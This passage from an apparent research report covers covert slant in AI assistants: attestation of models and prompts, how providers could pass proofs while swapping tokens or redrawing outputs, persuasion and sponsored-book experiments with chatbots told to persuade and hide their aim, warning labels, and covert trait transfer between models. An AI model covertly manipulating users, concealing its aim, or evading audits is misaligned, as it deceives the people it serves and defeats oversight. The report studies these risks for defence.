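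3. The user's software sends a new random number with its request, so that the provider can't reuse an old attestation.
4. The hardware signs the hashes together with the random number and a key for the encrypted connection. This ties the proof to the machine that is answering.
5. The user's software checks the signature and compares the hashes with the approved ones.
6. A signed, tamper-evident log records every change, and auditors inspect each new version before approving its hash.

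An independent developer should write the software for the fifth step. If the provider's own app does the checking, users have to trust the app instead of the server.

The formula doesn't list the system prompt, although Camargo includes it in his longer deployment manifest. Checks should cover the prompt, since the unauthorised change to Grok in 2025 was a change to its prompt. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a way to check a secret prompt. The owner publishes a commitment to the prompt in advance, and others compare the attested hash with that commitment. Material that an assistant fetches from the web is harder to cover, because nobody can approve it in advance.

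Attestation can also support claims about secret weights. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), a testing program runs inside a protected environment, measures a model on a benchmark, and issues a signed score tied to the hash of the weights. The paper's example tests resistance to malicious instructions, but an auditor could use mirrored brand questions instead. Customers could then verify that the model they are using got a particular score, without seeing its weights. The score would cover only what the auditor tested, so the test would need to include a provider's logit rule.

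### What proof costs, and who offers it

Cai and colleagues measured how much the protected environment slowed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 processor. With 64 requests at once, total output fell by about 3 per cent and the delay before the first word rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, output fell by 15 per cent. Large assistants run on many processors at once, so their slowdown could differ. Much of the extra work can be shared across answers. In *Trusted Model Environment*, the hardware hashes the weights once at startup, and one attestation can cover a whole batch of answers.

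Apple has used attestation in a large consumer service since 2024. An Apple device sends data to the company's Private Cloud Compute servers only if they attest to running software that Apple has listed in a public log. Apple designed this mainly to protect users' data, and software on the log can still give slanted answers.

Independent researcher Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that in November 2026, customers of the main closed models had no comparable way to verify the model, its precision or its hidden prompt. Song adds that attestation makes users depend on the chip maker's keys and security, and that current methods don't extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium processors. Cai and colleagues see provider adoption, more than speed, as the main barrier.

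*AEX* (2026) proposes a signed record of requests and answers, which is easier to deploy and works with existing services. The record would help a customer prove later what an assistant had told her, but it wouldn't prove which model ran. Song also objects that a signed receipt is only a statement from the company under suspicion.

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust a chip maker, because they let a provider prove, without revealing the weights, that it ran a computation. The proofs are still very slow to make. Song reports that an earlier system took about 71 to 93 times as long to make a proof as the model took to read the prompt. Song's own system checks random samples of the computation. It needed about 450 seconds to make one proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, though an ordinary processor could verify it in about 10 milliseconds.

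Song's design is meant to catch providers that save money by running less computation, and it is much weaker against covert slant. At the default setting, a provider could replace almost half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Stricter settings cost more, and even a 10 per cent limit on replaced tokens would let a provider change one brand name in a long recommendation. A provider could also redraw its random numbers until it got an answer it liked. If the model were equally likely to recommend either of two laptops, allowing one redraw would raise the chance of recommending the sponsor's laptop from 50 to 75 per cent.

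### A verified policy can still be a bad one

If the approved files include the sponsor's laptop rule, every attestation will be valid. The hashes will match, the log will be complete, and customers will have proof that the assistant added 2 to the logit for "reliable", as the provider declared. But attestation can't show that a policy is fair or make it understandable. If the scores come from a large classifier, auditors may know exactly which file ran and still not know which answers it favours.

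Measurements from mirrored questions would fill part of this gap. Suppose auditors find that an assistant emphasises safeguards in 70 per cent of its answers about regulation, and attestation confirms that an approved steering vector was active. A regulator would then have good evidence of the slant and a likely cause, and could test that cause by switching the vector off. It would still have to decide whether 70 per cent is too high, and an even split wouldn't necessarily be right, because the evidence may favour one side. Technical checks would give the engineer and her critics the same facts, but people would have to decide what the assistant should do.

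## How far hidden slant changes opinions and choices, and whether warnings help

Whether a 70 per cent emphasis on safeguards is a serious problem depends partly on how it affects readers. If it hardly changes their minds, or if a short notice protects them, a regulator can keep the rules light. Researchers have tested both possibilities on tens of thousands of people, but in most studies they measured opinions or choices within minutes of a single session.

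### Writing with a biased assistant

Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) describes two experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in 2026. The experiments come close to testing a hidden slant in an everyday tool. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. A second group saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could accept each one by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the model's arguments and then wrote without the assistant.

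Afterwards, the people who had used the assistant were closer to its position than the unaided writers were, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale (about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100). The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the information alone doesn't explain the shift.

About 30 per cent of those who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and Dolan reports that their opinions moved too. Williams-Ceci's wording, that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, could mean only that the average shift remained when the researchers counted them. This matters because users can't protect themselves by rejecting suggestions if reading them is enough to change their opinions.

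The second experiment had 1,097 participants, whose opinions the researchers had measured weeks earlier. Each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 gave suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative, depending on the topic. The opinions of participants who saw the biased suggestions moved toward the assistant's side, while the control group's didn't. Most of the participants who saw them called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most completely rejected the idea that it had influenced them.

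The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says "Nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

Williams-Ceci gives three possible reasons for the shift. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the assistant's arguments easier to recall. If either of the first two is right, a warning about the assistant may fail because people are responding to their own essays.

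An earlier experiment by Maurice Jakesch found a similar pattern (Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*). Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and significantly more likely to say they held that opinion. Jakesch also worked on the 2026 experiments, so the earlier result isn't a fully independent check. The 2026 experiments measured only short-term effects.

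### Arguing with a chatbot

Evidence on how long such effects last comes from experiments in which a model openly argued for one side. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. They compared people's opinions after a persuasive conversation with those of a control group that had none. One version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale, and a later version moved them by 11.8. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

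The researchers also tested what makes a model more persuasive:

- An instruction to provide facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be persuasive.
- A second model that picked the most promising of at least 12 draft replies added 2.3 points for open-weight models, but only about 0.6 for the leading commercial ones.
- Ten times as much computation in training would add about 1.6 points, according to their best-fitting curve.
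- Information about the individual user added about 0.4 points, and no form of personalisation added more than 1.

The last result makes Camargo's hypothetical provider, which steers each user by a different amount, somewhat less worrying. But the researchers personalised the arguments and didn't test what a provider could gain by choosing whom to steer.

Instructions on how to persuade people also made some models less accurate. When the later version of GPT-4o was told to provide facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. But telling a model to invent facts did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making many claims.

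*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four later experiments that compared AI with human persuaders across nearly 19,000 conversations. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. The table shows how much each group of persuaders changed political opinions, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

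| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

When debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the AI's was still 4.1 points larger. The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' sense that their partner had lied had almost no correlation with the share of those claims that was false.

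The AI also changed how much people donated. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while talking with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They detected no remaining effect from the human persuaders and no effect on a new donation. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

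The fading of a slant's effect matters less when people decide soon after encountering it. A changed opinion about fracking has to last until an election to affect a vote, but a shopper may buy a laptop within minutes. Someone who uses an assistant every day may also encounter the same slant again before the first effect has worn off. Researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

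These experiments probably overstate the effect of a covert slant in one conversation, because the models could argue without restraint and participants could see which side they were on. An assistant that has to seem balanced must leave out much of what made these models persuasive.

### Sponsored products inside a chat

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how much influence a model loses when it has to hide its aim. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a Kindle book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. They chose a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

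The last column of the table gives each participant's detection score, which is the share of the books she named as promoted that really were promoted. A participant who noticed no bias scores zero.

| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| first in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
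| chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| the same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chatbot that hid its aim is the closest of these to Camargo's Probability Placement. It raised sponsored choices by about 21 percentage points over chance, so roughly one participant in five ended up with a sponsored book because of the promotion. That is about 40 times the half-point shift in the earlier laptop example. Only 14.6 per cent of this group noticed any bias, compared with 22.3 per cent when the chatbot was not instructed to hide its aim.

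The harm in this case was small. The books were free, and because the researchers picked the sponsors at random, a sponsored book was on average as good as any other. Participants could swap their book for $1, and the share who kept it didn't differ significantly between groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups that had used a persuasive chatbot. A shopper about to spend €1,000 might be more careful, but she would lose more if the advice was bad.

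The labels lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Given the standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so the labels may have helped a little. Labelled promotion produced far more sponsored choices than hidden promotion. A seller who expects hidden promotion to require such restraint would therefore do better to persuade openly and add a label. Persuading hard without a label still worked best.

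Shoppers may be able to reduce sponsored recommendations by adding a short request to their prompt. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites earlier work in which most of 23 leading models, when softly nudged, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. The paper tested such requests, and the most effective one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47, averaged across ten open models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. The tests did not involve shoppers. A request can override an operator's instruction because the model reads both, but it can't switch off a logit bonus. A table of prices would still help then, because it would show the shopper that the sponsored flight costs twice as much.

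### Which warnings work

The strongest evidence that disclosure can help comes from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They recruited 1,500 British adults in July 2026, the week before the EU's transparency duties took effect. Each person discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that had instructions to argue for the policy and conceal that it was trying to persuade. The researchers presented the conversation to everyone as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and the chatbot behaved the same way for all three groups:

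- People who saw no notice moved 12.6 points toward the chatbot's position.
- People who saw a prominent label saying that AI had generated the content moved 13.1 points.
- People who saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the instruction to hide its goal, moved 6.3 points.

The AI label had no measurable effect, and the researchers could rule out one larger than 3.7 points in either direction. People noticed the label, and 98 per cent remembered it afterwards, but it made no difference because they already knew they were talking to an AI. Even without a label, at least 98 per cent said they had talked to a chatbot.

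The fuller notice halved the effect, with an estimated reduction for all 60 policies. People who saw it mentally argued back more and rated the chatbot as more manipulative. Some may also have under-reported how far their opinions had moved, because few people like to admit, moments after a warning, that a machine has manipulated them. The experiment measured opinions only just before and right after the chat, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that the notice might become less effective as people get used to it.

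*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) used 2,610 participants to test warning banners on a chatbot that flatters its users. According to one banner, the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The banners changed what participants thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that people adopted less of an AI's bias when they were warned that it could be wrong. Participants judged from pictures of tissue whether a patient had a disease, first with the AI's recommendations and then without them. Each group had only 52 to 100 people.

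| Study | What the notice told people | Effect of the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | the writing assistant is biased | none detected |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | this is AI | none detected |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | the chatbot's position, method and orders to hide its goal | halved the shift |
| Salvi and colleagues | the chatbot promotes some books, and which ones | small and uncertain |
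| *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* | the chatbot may agree when you are wrong | changed perceptions only |
| *Warning people about the risk of AI error* | the AI makes mistakes | reduced the bias people took on |

A warning plausibly works when people can act on it. In the medical task, participants could look at the tissue and judge for themselves. People who saw the policy notice knew which way the chatbot would push, so they knew what to argue against. But someone who knows only that her writing assistant is biased doesn't know how to correct for it.

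The book experiment doesn't fit this reading well, because the labels told people which books the chatbot was promoting. Perhaps people didn't mind the promotion because a sponsored novel can still be good, whereas the policy notice revealed an order to deceive them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested their notice only as a whole, so we can't tell whether the position, the method or the order to conceal made the difference.

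### From slanted text to steering

In the experiments with people described here, researchers slanted the models mainly through instructions and training. None of the experiments reports adding a steering vector to a model's activations or a score to its logits. The results show how slanted text affects readers, but they don't directly show that steering would have the same effect. Camargo cites several persuasion experiments as reasons for concern, but his argument about steering is conceptual.

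Part of that step is easy because readers respond to the words they read. If a steered model and an instructed model write the same text, it will have the same effect. Camargo's proof shows that a logit policy could in principle match the instructed model's text, but a real provider would probably use a cruder method.

Cruder steering may persuade much less. Political persuasion in these experiments depended heavily on the number of factual claims, and a bonus for the word "reliable" adds no facts. Such a bonus might still influence shopping, where a single word can decide the choice between two similar laptops. Activation steering can change more than single words. It made Golden Gate Claude repeatedly bring up the bridge, but steering at that strength was impossible to miss.

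The closest evidence comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, in which a model picked among draft replies. The researchers call this a form of post-training, but it fits the definition of a runtime policy because it worked during the conversation and didn't change the writing model's weights or instructions. With it, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model shifted people's opinions by about 9 points, up from about 6, which was roughly level with the earlier version of GPT-4o.

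A provider can therefore make a model more persuasive at runtime without adding any words to the prompt. But this model already had instructions to persuade, and the researchers trained the picker on more than 56,000 conversations with measured changes of opinion. An assistant company would need similar data. For shopping, its records of clicks and purchases might work.

### When the reader is another model

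Language models also process text from other models, when developers train new models on it or when one program passes its output to another. A slant can spread this way even if no person could find it in the text.

The best-known example is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. As Shah, Chooi and colleagues describe it in *Covert Influence Between Language Models*, a model with some trait, such as a preference for a particular animal, generates sequences of numbers that have nothing to do with animals. A second model trained on those numbers picks up the trait, provided both models started from the same weights.

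Shah and colleagues repeated this and tested other routes. Each time, they instructed a "sender" model to have some tendency and measured whether a "receiver" adopted it.

| What the receiver learned from | Tendency | Result |
|---|---|---|
| training on the sender's numbers | liking an animal | passed to a copy of the same model; selected samples did not make it pass to a smaller relative |
| training on the sender's ordinary prose, with mentions of the animal removed | liking an animal | passed to the same model and to a smaller relative |
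| training on its own text, with the sender's word probabilities as a guide | answering English questions in Hindi | 83% of answers in the strongest case, compared with 44% for randomly chosen prompts |
| reading a system prompt that seemed neutral | picking an option it usually rejects | rose from 3% to 58% of answers |
| reading 10 or 20 harmless-looking examples | giving harmful or hostile answers | 5 to 12% of answers in most cases, compared with almost none |

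The last two routes involve no training, so one model could influence another by writing something the other reads. In both cases, an AI judge checked the material and found little or no sign of the intended influence.

These figures are upper limits because the researchers selected the examples or prompts most likely to work, which they note current models don't seem able to do unaided. The senders also had explicit instructions, so the experiments don't show that models try to influence one another on their own.

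A trait hidden in numbers, where a person could find no sign of it, was hard to transfer from one model to another. Influence in ordinary prose transferred more easily, even between models from different companies, but it tended to follow features of meaning that a careful reader could in principle recognise. Shah and colleagues caution that the failed transfer through numbers is a null result for one pair of models, and they cite other work in which such a transfer occurred.

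The pattern resembles activation watermarks, which only a closely related model could read. It suggests that the least visible transfers are most likely inside a single company. If a provider trained its next assistant on text from a current one steered toward a sponsor, the new model might keep the preference even after the provider deleted the steering rule. These experiments did not test a steered sender, so this is only a possibility. In that case, an auditor would find no runtime policy, and the provider might sincerely believe it had removed the slant.

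### What the results mean for the four views

The experiments give mixed support to the view that purpose separates legitimate use from covert influence. The e-book readers would have made the same choices if the chatbot had learned its preferences by accident, so a rule based only on purpose would miss some influence. But people do care about purpose. Those who saw the campaign chatbot's instructions judged its methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties than those who saw only the AI label.

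A small open-weight model with a reply picker matched a version of GPT-4o in persuasiveness, so restricting the big assistants would stop fewer persuaders than one might hope. A small operator would still lack the big assistants' audience.

Users often miss bias, which strengthens the case for technical checks. If only 15 per cent notice any bias, and most users of a slanted writing tool call it balanced, regulators can't wait for complaints. The experiments also suggest that auditors should do more than count favourable words. They could ask mirrored questions and count the factual claims the assistant offers for each side, since an answer can sound even-handed and still give one side three times as many facts. When text is used to train a new model, checking the text may not reveal hidden influence, so auditors would have to test how the new model behaves.

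The form of disclosure that the law now requires works worst. In the British experiment, an AI label that followed the EU's design did not reduce the chatbot's influence. A notice that states the direction and purpose of the slant works better, which supports the earlier standard that a reader should be able to predict from a notice which way a policy moves the answers. But in the one experiment that tested such a notice, it removed only half of the effect. It also made people think worse of the campaign, so few companies are likely to adopt such notices unless the law requires them.

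How much this counts against disclosure depends on its purpose. If disclosure is meant to let people decide what to trust, they may reasonably learn that a chatbot has a sponsor and still take its advice, as many e-book readers did. If it is meant to remove the influence, the evidence so far is against it, most clearly for writing assistants, where people's opinions shifted as much when they knew about the bias as when they didn't. Protecting them would probably require limits on the slant itself.
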